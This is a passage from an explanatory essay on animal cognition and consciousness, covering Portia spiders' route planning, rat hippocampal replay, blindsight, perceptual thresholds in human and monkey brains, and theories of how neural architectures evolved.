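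An experimenter could test whether *Portia* stores more than this by showing it the routes, covering them, and then revealing the prey. A spider that can only trace a path with its eyes should choose at random, while one that remembers the layout should still choose correctly. In the experiments so far, the spiders saw the prey and the routes together.

*Portia* remembers some details of absent prey. In experiments that Cross and colleagues describe, a shutter hid a dead spider for 90 seconds just as *P. africana* was about to attack it. Fewer *P. africana* attacked if prey of a different species or colour had replaced it, but turning the same prey to face another way made no difference. In another test, spiders were less likely to finish a detour if one prey item had become two, even after up to 21 minutes. They did not react when three became four or six. These results show memory rather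 than planning, since the spider might compare the old prey with the new only when the new one appears.

*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers should start from what they already know about an animal rather than automatically assume the simplest mechanism. *Portia* sees very well, hunts spiders with varied habits and has relatively large brain centres for learning, so complex cognition would not be surprising. This is a good reason to take planning seriously, but the experiment with covered routes would still be needed to tell whether the spider has stored the layout or is searching with its eyes.

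### Reading a rat's position from its brain

In rats, researchers can look for the imagined journey itself in the activity of neurons. The hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, contains neurons called place cells. Each fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, so the combined activity of many place cells usually shows where the rat is, but sometimes it matches somewhere else.

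An example with made-up numbers shows how researchers can tell. Suppose cell A fires 8 times a second on average in the left arm of a maze and once a second elsewhere, while cell B does the same for the right arm. A rat is standing at the junction. In a quarter of a second, A fires twice and B does not fire. If a cell fires m times on average in that period, and its firing is otherwise random, then:

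chance of firing n times = mⁿ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ n!

Multiplying the chances for the two cells gives:

| Possible place | Average for A | Average for B | Chance of seeing 2 and 0 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 2 | 0.25 | 0.211 | 90% |
| Junction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 8% |
| Right arm | 0.25 | 2 | 0.003 | 1% |

If all three places were equally likely to begin with, the activity most probably represents the left arm, although the rat is at the junction. Real decoders use many more cells.

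In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish described activity like this in rats that paused at a choice point and turned their heads from side to side. The rats' place cells briefly represented the paths ahead. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, found that rats do not need to pause for this to happen. As rats ran towards a fork, the activity sometimes switched between the left and right arms about every 125 milliseconds. A rat running at 50 centimetres a second covers about 6 centimetres in that time.

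The switching was synchronized with the theta rhythm, a regular wave of activity in the hippocampus. Within each wave, activity representing the arm the rat would not choose tended to occur in the second half. Shuffling the order of the waves produced as much regular alternation in only about 3 of every 1,000 attempts, so the alternation was unlikely to be noise. The cells also tended more strongly to fire on every other wave before the fork than on the way back.

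The rat could take only one of the two arms next, so activity representing both cannot simply be a command for its next movement. Nor did the activity reliably predict which arm the rat would choose. The rat may have been considering both options, or its hippocampus may represent them automatically whenever a path divides. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, report that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions, also alternates between representing different future paths. Information about the options may therefore be available to other parts of the brain, but this does not show that those parts compare them.

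### A plan or a memory?

When a rat stops or sleeps, its place cells sometimes fire in rapid sequences, as if it were running along a path in about a tenth of a second. Researchers call this replay, and they disagree about whether rats use it to plan.

*The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes two results that support the idea that replay is used for planning. In one, rats that had learned a maze with two choices tended to replay the correct path just before choosing. In the other, rats in an open arena had to return to a goal that moved each day, and their replay was strongly biased towards paths from their current position to the new goal.

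In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) suspected that a goal might appear in replay because the rat had often found food there, rather than because it was about to go there. To separate these possibilities, they trained four rats in a maze with eight arms, only one of which held a large reward. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved without warning and the rat had to search again. Before each choice, the rat waited for up to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan.

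While the rats were searching, the previous goal, which no longer held food, made up about 20 per cent of their replay of distant arms before a choice. If they had replayed all eight arms equally, it would have been 12.5 per cent. Replay of the arm they were about to enter was only slightly above 12.5 per cent in two rats and no higher in the other two. Replaying the previous goal did not change how likely a rat was to return there. When the rats knew where the food was but went to the wrong arm, they had replayed the correct arm no less than usual.

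Rats did replay the current goal more often, but mainly after they had collected at least five rewards there. They also replayed arms they had not visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps preserve memories and does not guide the next choice. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports that, in four rats learning to avoid a shock, nearly all replay happened where they collected their reward between trials, and very little happened at the choice point.

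This is strong evidence against treating replay as a plan whenever it shows a path ahead, but weaker evidence that rats never plan with it. Gillespie's rats were experts at the task, and a rat that already knows where the food is may have little need to plan. The result also concerns replay during pauses, not the slower alternation that Kay and colleagues saw in running rats.

Computer models have not settled the matter, because quite different models produce something like replay. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* compares replay in rats with the routes that an artificial agent simulates before it moves. Diekmann, Cheng and Piray (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, propose a partly random process that favours strong and similar experiences and avoids repeating the last one. This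 process has no goal, but it can generate sequences the animal has never experienced, so even a new route in replay need not be a plan.

In people, replay may help with both planning and preserving memories. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they tended to replay paths they had not visited recently, as Gillespie's rats did.

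### Calling up a distant place

Researchers can test whether rats can control these representations by rewarding them for producing one. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) first had rats run on a ball to move through a virtual arena, while a computer learned which brain activity went with which place. Then they disconnected the ball. In one task, the rat moved through the arena only when its hippocampus produced the activity for a place other than its current location. In another, it stayed at the centre and used the same kind of activity to move an object to a goal and hold it there.

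Three rats managed both tasks with little training, and a fourth failed. The three took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal with their brain activity and 6.9 seconds by running, but part of the difference was due to a delay in the equipment. In the object task, they kept the ball still for up to 44 seconds at a time, usually while moving the object to the goal or holding it there. The goals appeared in arbitrary places, so the rats could not have succeeded by learning one rewarded pattern of activity. But a tall marker always showed where the goal was, and the rats could see the results of their activity on the screen, so they had some sensory information about the distant place.

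In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* (Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), six rats explored a two-armed maze and then returned to a central port, from which they could not see the ends of the arms. Whenever a rat's place cells represented the end of the target arm, a tone sounded and the rat could collect food at the port. No marker or other cue showed the rat which arm to represent, and the researchers switched the target every three days.

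The rats represented the target about twice as often as in earlier sessions, when they had earned food by turning their heads. In 65 to 75 per cent of the successful cases, the activity included only the target or jumped straight to it. It ran along the arm, as if the rat were mentally walking there, in no more than 4 per cent.

This is the best evidence that a rat can call up a place without a cue. However, the rats learned this by trial and error, as a Skinnerian creature does. Food may have strengthened whatever activity came before it, without the rat recalling the arm in any richer sense. The representation also didn't help the rat decide anything, because producing it was the whole task.

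### Degrees of detachment

Evidence from several animals can be arranged by how far a representation has come away from its stimulus.

| Type | Example | What the animal still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Lingering trace | A toad keeps walking after a worm vanishes | A movement it has already begun |
| Remembered target | A fly turns back towards a vanished stripe | A direction it has just seen |
| Surveyed route | *Portia* heads for the pole that leads to hidden prey | An earlier view of the prey and the routes |
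| Freely recalled place | A rat represents the end of an arm it cannot see | Earlier visits, and food when it succeeds |

Intermediate cases are easy to imagine. A toad whose trace lasted long enough to guide a new turn would be much like the fly, and a fly that could remember which of two paths led to the stripe would be much like *Portia*. The table shows no exact point at which a representation becomes independent of its stimulus.

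A representation can also become more detached by lasting longer, needing less of a cue, or serving more purposes, and these do not always increase together. A bee recruited by a dance needs a cue, but it can represent food it has never encountered. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* puts replay at its lowest level, "level 0", because an animal could have replay without being aware that an event belongs to the past or future. Even when a place comes to mind without a cue, the animal may have no sense of remembering it.

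*Portia* has the clearer claim to thought, although rats can represent places with much less help from their surroundings. The spider saw everything it needed only minutes earlier and may remember just one pole, but that memory determines where it goes while the prey is out of sight. Researchers have not yet shown as clearly that a rat chooses one path over another *because* of the places its hippocampus has just represented.

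## The human brain at the edge of seeing

Unlike spiders and rats, people can say whether they saw something. Researchers can therefore show someone a picture that is almost too faint or brief to see, ask about it, and look for a threshold within one brain. This threshold concerns when a stimulus becomes conscious, which is a separate question from where minds begin among animals.

### Blindsight

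A man known as GY lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain in a road accident when he was eight. This area, at the back of the head, is where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips writes that GY says he has lost all vision to his right and that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts". When researchers flashed bright spots on that side, he reported seeing almost none of them.

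GY does much better when researchers make him guess. He can tell which way something is moving on his blind side. In some conditions he is right almost 100 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. He can also distinguish emotional expressions on faces. An earlier patient, DB, had damage on the right side of his brain and said he saw nothing in the left half of his view, but he could tell X's from O's there. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues called this ability blindsight.

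Most researchers think blindsight is perception without consciousness. The toad passes a good test of perception when it judges the size of a worm, but if these researchers are right, an animal could pass such a test without consciously seeing anything.

Phillips thinks that blindsight patients do see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. His argument uses signal detection theory, which treats each look as producing an internal signal that varies from one occasion to the next. A person says "yes, I saw it" only if the signal is above a certain level, called the criterion. Suppose the signal averages 0 when nothing is there and 2 when there is a spot, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases:

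| Criterion | Says yes when there is a spot | Says yes when there is nothing | Picks which of two intervals had the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (moderate) | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| 4 (very cautious) | 2% | almost never | 92% |

The cautious person denies seeing 98 per cent of the spots, but is as good as anyone else at saying when each one appeared, because that only requires choosing the interval with the stronger signal. Someone could therefore look blind in one test and sighted in the other, despite having the same weak conscious vision in both.

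In their reply, *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. But they point to other cases in which awareness is clearly worse than the patient's performance would suggest, and they think blindsight is important because of this gap. They add that a shift in the criterion may affect what people perceive as well as how they answer.

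*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) describes two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. On the affected side of their vision, the monkeys were better at choosing where a spot was than at reporting whether there was one. This gap remained when sensitivity was measured in a way that corrects for caution in reporting, so caution alone cannot explain it. The gap did not appear for barely visible spots on the healthy side, so blindsight does not seem to be just like very faint normal vision.

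Phillips can answer that the criterion is unstable as well as cautious. In the example above, if the criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, measured sensitivity in the yes-or-no task would drop from 2 to about 1.4, while the choice between intervals would be unaffected. He then has to explain why the criterion varies more on the damaged side, and he thinks the reason is the strangeness of the patients' experience.

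The way researchers ask patients about their experience also matters. The case study *Seeing without seeing* reports that a patient called GR seemed to have ordinary blindsight in two experiments, but a third, which used a different method of reporting experience, suggested poor conscious vision. Phillips is right that a patient's denial of seeing is weak evidence that they have no awareness at all. But his argument does less to explain away the gap between how well patients perform and how much they seem to experience.

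### Seventeen milliseconds

In people with undamaged brains, researchers can move a stimulus across the threshold in small steps. A common method is masking, in which a second image shown soon after the first can stop people from noticing the first. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, showed faces for about 8 milliseconds and varied the time between the start of the face and the start of the mask. They adjusted the contrast so that each person would see about half the faces when the mask started 50 milliseconds after the face.

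| Time before the mask | 17 ms | 33 ms | 50 ms | 67 ms | 83 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces seen | 1% | 4% | 58% | 89% | 95% |

Going from 33 to 50 milliseconds added 54 percentage points, but the same increase from 67 to 83 added only 6.

The change can look even more abrupt when people rate how clearly they saw something. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, used the attentional blink, in which people often miss a word that appears shortly after another target. Participants rated the word's visibility on a continuous scale, but mostly used the scale as if it had only two positions. During the blink, they either identified the word as well as they did outside the blink or did not detect it at all.

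In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (2007), Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene looked for brain activity that rose in the same way. Twelve people were shown a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of letters. They said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated how visible it had been. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response as a series of waves.

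The earliest waves were nearly the same whether the mask came early or late. Others grew as the delay increased, but without the sudden rise seen in people's ratings. Only a late wave called the P3, which began to differ about 270 milliseconds after the digit, rose steeply at the same delays as the ratings. At a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, the P3 was again the only wave that differed significantly between digits people saw and digits they missed.

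This fits the global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene helped to develop. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available, for example to the systems for speech, memory and planning. If activity reaches a certain level, recurrent connections between distant regions keep it going and spread it. Supporters call this sudden, widespread activity "ignition".

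Even missed digits produced a small P3, compared with trials in which only the mask appeared. At delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people were also better than chance at comparing the digit with 5 when they said they had not seen it. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) reports recordings from inside the brains of ten patients, in which masked words also activated many areas of the cortex. Most of this activity came in the first 300 milliseconds, without the coordination between distant areas that the theory links to consciousness.

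### Where a faint spot gets lost

Scalp electrodes give only a rough idea of where activity comes from. Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues, in *The threshold for conscious report* (2018), recorded directly from monkeys' brains. A faint circle appeared for a twentieth of a second, and after a short delay the monkey looked towards where it had been. If there had been no circle, the monkey looked at a grey dot instead. To measure how much activity survived when a monkey missed the circle, the researchers calculated:

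miss fraction = activity when missed ÷ activity when reported × 100%

The researchers compared trials with the same contrast. For the easiest circles, the miss fraction was 83 per cent in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, but only 22 per cent in part of the frontal cortex. Most of the signal had therefore reached V4 and faded before or within the frontal area. For the hardest circles, much more of the signal was lost early, and the miss fraction was 46 per cent in the primary visual cortex and 14 per cent in V4.

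Activity in the visual areas did not determine what the monkey would report. An easy-to-see circle that the monkey missed produced at least as much activity there as a hard-to-see one that it reported. Frontal activity distinguished reported from missed circles at every contrast. It also rose when a monkey reported a circle that wasn't there.

The monkey could detect the circle on one trial and miss it at the same contrast on another, partly because its brain was in a different state beforehand. By combining measures taken before the circle appeared, such as pupil size and brain rhythms, the researchers could predict with nearly 60 per cent accuracy whether the monkey would detect it.

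### Seeing or reporting?

Some of the frontal cells that van Vugt and colleagues recorded help to plan eye movements, and the monkeys answered by moving their eyes. The jump in activity might therefore come from producing the answer rather than from the experience of seeing. Studies of people may have the same problem, because pressing a button or rating a picture also requires a decision.

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, tried to remove the decision. They also pointed out that earlier studies had mostly relied on averages, which cannot distinguish a true split between two states from a gradual response that happens to rise steeply. Suppose a sound near the threshold produces these responses on four occasions:

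| | Responses | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| One varying state | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.7 |

If there are two states, responses should vary most near the threshold, where some sounds produce one state and some the other. Well above or below it, nearly all responses should be alike.

Twenty people listened for vowels in noise. The variation in their brain activity showed no such peak for roughly the first quarter of a second. The peak appeared after that, and a model with two states fitted the activity best from about 250 to 700 milliseconds. When the same people heard the sounds while doing unrelated tasks, the wave resembling a P3 disappeared, but other late activity remained and still split into two states.

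At random moments in these sessions, the researchers asked people what was on their minds. About 19 per cent of the time, people said they were thinking about the sound, and the brain activity after the sound predicted these answers better than chance. This is good evidence that the split does not depend on having to report the sound, although thinking about a sound involves more than hearing it.

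In Sergent's two-state model, unheard sounds are equivalent to silence. That is probably too simple for vision, because Del Cul and colleagues found a small P3 for missed digits.

Cohen and colleagues also had people watch for green rings instead of reporting whether they saw a face. The P3 again disappeared. An earlier wave, between 250 and 290 milliseconds, now rose steeply at about the delays at which people had reported seeing faces in the other half of the experiment. The researchers had to assume that people saw the faces equally often when nobody asked about them. Even so, both studies suggest that the P3 has more to do with reporting than Del Cul and colleagues thought, and that some other steep change remains when the P3 is absent.

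### Glimpses

The case for an all-or-none change also depends on which answers people can give. In 2004 Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard showed people shapes briefly and asked them to describe the shapes in their own words and develop categories for what they experienced. This produced a four-level scale: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. A brief glimpse meant that people felt something was there but couldn't say what.

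Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, argued against Sergent and Dehaene that there are different levels of conscious perception. A scale with ends labelled "not seen" and "maximal visibility" may encourage people to use only the ends, because it doesn't show where a glimpse belongs. People given four labelled levels, however, may feel they ought to use all four, and neither scale gives direct access to the experience.

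How cautious people are about saying they saw something also affects the brain data, because researchers use people's answers to sort the trials. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* found that when people were more cautious, researchers could decode more about the target from their brain activity, even on trials that counted as unconscious. On some of those trials, cautious people may have glimpsed the target but chosen the lowest category.

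Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, propose that both sides are partly right. Experience of simple features, such as colour, may come in degrees, while experience of meaning, such as which word or number is on the screen, may be all-or-none. This would help explain why Sergent and Dehaene found two clusters with words, while Ramsøy and Overgaard found glimpses with simple shapes. Experience could also begin suddenly and then vary by degree, like light from a lamp with a switch and a dimmer. Sergent's model allows for this, since louder vowels can produce more activity within the higher state.

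### The joint test

Supporters of the workspace theory and of integrated information theory agreed in advance on experiments that could count against either. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself as a whole, and that in people the relevant network is probably towards the back of the cortex. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Researchers who supported neither theory tested 256 people, using brain scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

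Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half. All were easy to see. The main predictions fared as follows:

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries what people consciously see | It distinguished faces from objects, but not one face or object from another, and showed little sign of which way a face was turned |
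| Workspace | The prefrontal cortex responds when a picture appears and again when it vanishes | Of 655 electrodes there, 123 responded when it appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses |
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the picture | Supported, though at only 25 of 657 electrodes, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second |
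| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised while the picture is visible | They did so only briefly |

The missing second response is a serious problem for the workspace theory. What people see changes when a picture vanishes, so the theory implies that the workspace should update. Poor equipment probably doesn't explain the missing response, because the same method found responses to the picture's disappearance in visual areas. Another analysis found one prefrontal electrode with roughly the expected pattern, but its responses came too early.

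This failure counts against one theory of what the steep change near the threshold is for. It does not overturn the earlier evidence for the change itself, because the joint test never compared seen with unseen pictures. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, and supporters of either theory could keep its central idea but revise their view of which brain areas are involved.

The problem was still unresolved in late 2026. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, published that October, argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements, since several theories share some of the failed predictions. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out plans to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates, in which individual cells are easier to record.

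### From one brain to many species

These experiments varied the delay before a mask, the contrast of a circle or the loudness of a vowel, while the brain's wiring stayed essentially the same. None of them compared simpler brains with more complex ones. A sneeze builds up and then happens all at once, but that doesn't mean sneezing evolved in a single step. Ignition could likewise be sudden in every animal that has it, even if it first evolved as a weak, brief form that reached few parts of the brain.

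A sudden switch in brain activity is not enough to show consciousness either. Neurons in the nematode's smell circuit also switch on and off together, but this gives little reason to think the worm experiences the smell.

Ignition would be more useful for comparing species if researchers knew that it produced consciousness or reliably came with it. Monkeys show something like it, and mice may too. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* (2024) describes a late wave of activity in the mouse's primary visual cortex that is correlated with reporting a stimulus. In a model based on the recordings, the parietal cortex, rather than the prefrontal cortex further forward in the brain, ultimately determined whether this wave occurred. If the wiring differs this much even among mammals, failing to find human-like ignition in a bee, which has no cortex, would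 not show that the bee is unconscious.

The experiments show that a small change in a stimulus can put the same brain into a very different state. The change is steep, but it isn't a sharp threshold. In Del Cul's experiment, the delay at which people began to see the digits averaged 44 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 10 between people. Even a single person had a range of delays at which they sometimes saw the same digit and sometimes didn't.

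## How nervous systems differ in wiring, and whether gradual growth can yield something new

A slight change in a picture can determine whether a person sees it. Between species, the brain itself also differs, both in how many neurons it has and in how they connect. The table lists these differences alongside what each animal can do. A question mark means the evidence is thin or disputed, and a dash marks a missing figure. Most of the wiring labels come from Barron, Halina and Klein's scheme, explained below.

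| Animal | Neurons | Main wiring | Flexible action | Learning | Constancy | Lasting internal model | Stimulus independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with only a spinal cord | – | Local circuits, some loops | Yes | Yes? | Partly? | No | No |
| Box jellyfish | About 4,000 in the rhopalia, plus nerve nets | Decentralised? | Yes | Yes? | Partly? | No | No |
| Nematode | 302 | Centralised, mainly feed-forward? | Yes | Yes | Partly? | No? | No |
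| Toad | – | Laminated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brief? | Slight |
| Fruit fly | About 199,000 in the brain | Recurrent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Honeybee | Under 1 million | Recurrent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but map disputed | Yes |
| Jumping spider (*Portia*) | Perhaps tens of thousands | Recurrent? | Yes | Yes | Partly? | Yes? | Yes |
| Rat | – | Laminated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Human | About 85 billion | Reflective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

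The tests rank the animals differently. Every animal acts flexibly to some extent, even a frog without a brain, so flexibility does not distinguish them. Learning barely distinguishes them either, although the evidence for learning in the spinal cord comes from mice rather than frogs. The toad ranks alongside humans on constancy but much closer to the nematode on stimulus independence. Constancy and learning can also occur separately. A box jellyfish must bump into things to learn when to turn, whereas young midwife toads may come to judge size without practice.

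### Why counting neurons is not enough

Neuron numbers are uncertain even in well-studied animals. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted about 199,000 neurons in the fruit fly's brain alone, but the recent wiring map of a fly's brain and nerve cord together has only about 160,000.

Neuron counts often differ enough between species to compare anyway, but they predict ability badly. The box jellyfish has about 13 times as many neurons in its rhopalia as the nematode has in its whole body, yet it does no better in the table. Nobody has counted a jumping spider's neurons, but Cross and colleagues point out that estimates for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands. A fruit fly has several times more, but the experiments on flies show nothing like *Portia*'s choice between two routes it has looked over in advance.

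Elephants have more neurons than people. Cross and colleagues estimate about 100 billion for elephants and 85 billion for people, while *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* gives elephants three times the human number. The same review reports that mouse lemurs do as well as monkeys on a primate intelligence test, although their brains are one two-hundredth the size.

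A smaller brain does not always have fewer neurons, either. *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains* cites measurements of a spider species whose young have brains about 4 per cent the size of adults' by volume. Because their cells are much smaller, the young may have roughly as many neurons as adults. In a closely related species, the young spiders' behaviour was just as adaptable as the adults'.

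Brain size and neuron number still matter. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* cites a strong relationship between absolute brain size and self-control in animals. But across species, the correlations between neuron number and ability are noisy, and they weaken as researchers include more distantly related animals. Barron and Mourmourakis (2024), in *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number*, propose using the variety of animal brains to test how a network's structure and size limit what it can do.

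In *Reptiles Are the Real Bird Brains*, Fessl reports that neuron numbers rose significantly only four times in more than 300 million years of reptile, bird and mammal evolution.

### Five architectures

Barron and colleagues compare brains by their computational architecture, which depends mainly on how signals travel from the senses to the muscles and what the brain can store on the way. They think five architectures have appeared in animals. Each made it possible for ordinary natural selection to produce abilities that had been out of reach.

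Without neurons, signals have to spread through a body chemically, which is slow. In a *decentralised* nervous system, such as the hydra's, neurons carry signals quickly, but sense cells mostly influence nearby muscles and no centre coordinates the whole body. Once a body has a nerve net, parts of the net can specialise, as the hydra's three networks have. Simple learning, including basic associations, can also evolve.

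In a *centralised* nervous system, such as a nematode's or a flatworm's, signals run from the main sense organs to a brain, and from there to the body. Using the brain as a hub saves wiring. Linking ten parts of a body directly to one another takes 45 connections, and an eleventh part needs ten more. If each part connects only to the hub, ten parts need ten connections and an eleventh needs one more. The brain can also combine information from several senses, which lets an animal learn that a cue means different things in different settings. But damage to the brain can disable the whole animal.

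Insect brains have a *recurrent* architecture, with about as much feedback as forward flow. This allows one circuit to do a job in several passes. For example, one way to find the square root of 2 is to start with a guess of 1, then repeatedly average the current guess with 2 divided by that guess:

1 → 1.5 → 1.417 → 1.414

A feed-forward network would need a separate stage for every step of a task, whereas a recurrent network can send its output back through the same stage as many times as the task requires. Barron and colleagues think that circulating signals also allowed working memory, learning about events separated in time, and simple predictions of an action's effects to evolve. They include learning simple abstract relationships too, but this is less convincing because the artificial bee network that Barron helped to build learns "same" and "different" without keeping a signal circulating.

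Vertebrates and octopuses have a *laminated* architecture, in which several recurrent systems work in parallel and influence one another. In mammals, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select a goal, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movement. With practice, some of the control shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum. Birds probably have an equivalent arrangement in clusters of cells, so a laminated architecture doesn't need physical layers. The parallel systems let an animal predict the results of an action over several timescales. They also make further change easier, because one pathway can take on a new function while another keeps the old one.

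Humans have a *reflective* architecture, meaning that the brain can represent its own flow of signals and change it, a little like a computer program that edits its own code. For example, a person can decide to do a sum in a different order or follow a method that someone else has described. Barron and colleagues connect this ability with language but leave open which came first. Reflection is the weakest part of their scheme because they reject definitions of transitions based on abilities rather than wiring, yet identify reflection largely by what people can do with it.

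Barron and colleagues stress that a transition need not be sudden or dramatic, and that it may add no new ability at first. They suggest that efficiency was the main cause. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its energy, so natural selection should favour wiring that does the same work with less energy. An animal with a few new feedback loops might have behaved exactly like its parents, and the loops might have become useful for something else only in its distant descendants.

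If this is right, small, unremarkable steps can produce a large difference in organisation. But Barron and colleagues describe only how this could have happened. Brains rarely fossilise, so it is hard to check whether efficiency drove each transition.

### Coordination before neurons

Bodies had to coordinate themselves before neurons existed. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, calls the start of this coordination "transition zero" and describes three stages.

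In collective coordination, ordinary cells adjust to one another without any cells that specialise in signalling. A sponge has no neurons, but it can contract its whole body in a kind of sneeze, which is slow because the signals pass between neighbouring cells. In specialised coordination, some cells specialise in signalling, including neurons and cells that release hormones. In integrated coordination, these cells form larger structures, such as nerve cords and brains.

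Each change can happen gradually. Placozoans, microscopic flat animals without neurons, are partway from the collective to the specialised stage. Cells in their upper surface contract and exchange chemical signals to change the animal's shape, but this surface also has other functions.

Nejad Kourki's last two stages closely match the first two of Barron and colleagues' transitions. However, Barron and colleagues class jellyfish as decentralised, whereas Nejad Kourki describes the rhopalia of box jellyfish as locally integrated organs. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Barron and colleagues refer to the whole animal and Nejad Kourki to its parts.

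### Objections to transitions

The idea of major transitions comes from a 1995 list by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, which ran from the first groups of replicating molecules to human language. As *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains, critics complained that the items did not belong together. When single cells formed multicellular organisms, units that had reproduced independently became parts of a larger unit, but nothing like that happened when people began to speak.

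Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, thinks that Barron and colleagues avoid this problem by using a single criterion, but finds their explanation incomplete. Whether a circuit is efficient depends on how the animal lives. A circuit for remembering where flowers are saves a bee a lot of flying, but it would waste energy in an animal that never visits flowers. Efficiency therefore cannot explain a transition unless the explanation also specifies what the brain had to do.

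Saberi also compares the scheme with that of Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who define five transitions mainly by types of learning. They say more about how a brain changes as it develops, but they risk explaining early changes by benefits that came much later. Saberi suggests that wiring and learning influenced each other. This seems more plausible than treating either as the sole cause, because new wiring can let an animal learn more, and what it learns can make further wiring worthwhile. Saberi treats transitions as a natural category without sharp boundaries.

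Any list of stages can also suggest a ladder with humans at the top. Barron and colleagues reject that reading and describe a branching tree instead. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, urge researchers to pay more attention to abilities that evolved separately in different lineages. Barton and Barrett criticise the related habit of treating parts of the brain as general-purpose computers that differ mainly in capacity, and considering them in isolation from the body and senses they serve.

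Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, doubt that changes in brain structure explain enough. It is still unclear, they argue, how more neurons or better connections would produce advanced cognition. They start instead with simple rules for remembering and forgetting. In one example, an animal's memory of an object gains 1 unit of strength at each sighting and loses 0.1 units a minute. It becomes permanent at 4 units. If the animal sees the object every five minutes:

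net gain between sightings = 1 − (5 × 0.1) = 0.5

The memory becomes permanent after about half an hour. If the animal sees the object only once an hour, the memory fades completely each time and never becomes permanent.

Under the same rule, a small, gradual change in the rate of forgetting can determine whether the animal learns about the object. Suppose the animal still sees the object every five minutes, but evolution raises the rate of forgetting to 0.19 units a minute. The net gain is now 0.05 units per sighting, and the memory takes five hours to become permanent. At 0.21 units a minute, the memory disappears between sightings and never builds up.

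Lotem and Halpern describe computer simulations in which gradual changes led from simple associations to chains of associations, and then to a network that represents the animal's surroundings. More storage alone would not have the same effect. Twenty objects can form more than a million combinations, most of them meaningless, so an animal also needs to forget selectively.

Lotem and Halpern's model is a good argument against the need for sudden leaps, but Barron and colleagues' account does not require leaps either. The points in the model's network do not correspond to individual neurons, so the model does not show what wiring a brain would need.

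### How stronger feedback creates a memory

A simple equation shows how a smooth change in wiring can produce a new kind of activity. It can describe one cell or a group of cells acting together. Let x be the activity, from 0 (silent) to 1 (the maximum):

dx/dt = −x + S(wx + I)

The left side is the rate at which activity changes. On the right, −x makes activity fade, w is the strength of the cell's feedback to itself, and I is the input from outside. S is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that always gives a value between 0 and 1:

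S(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

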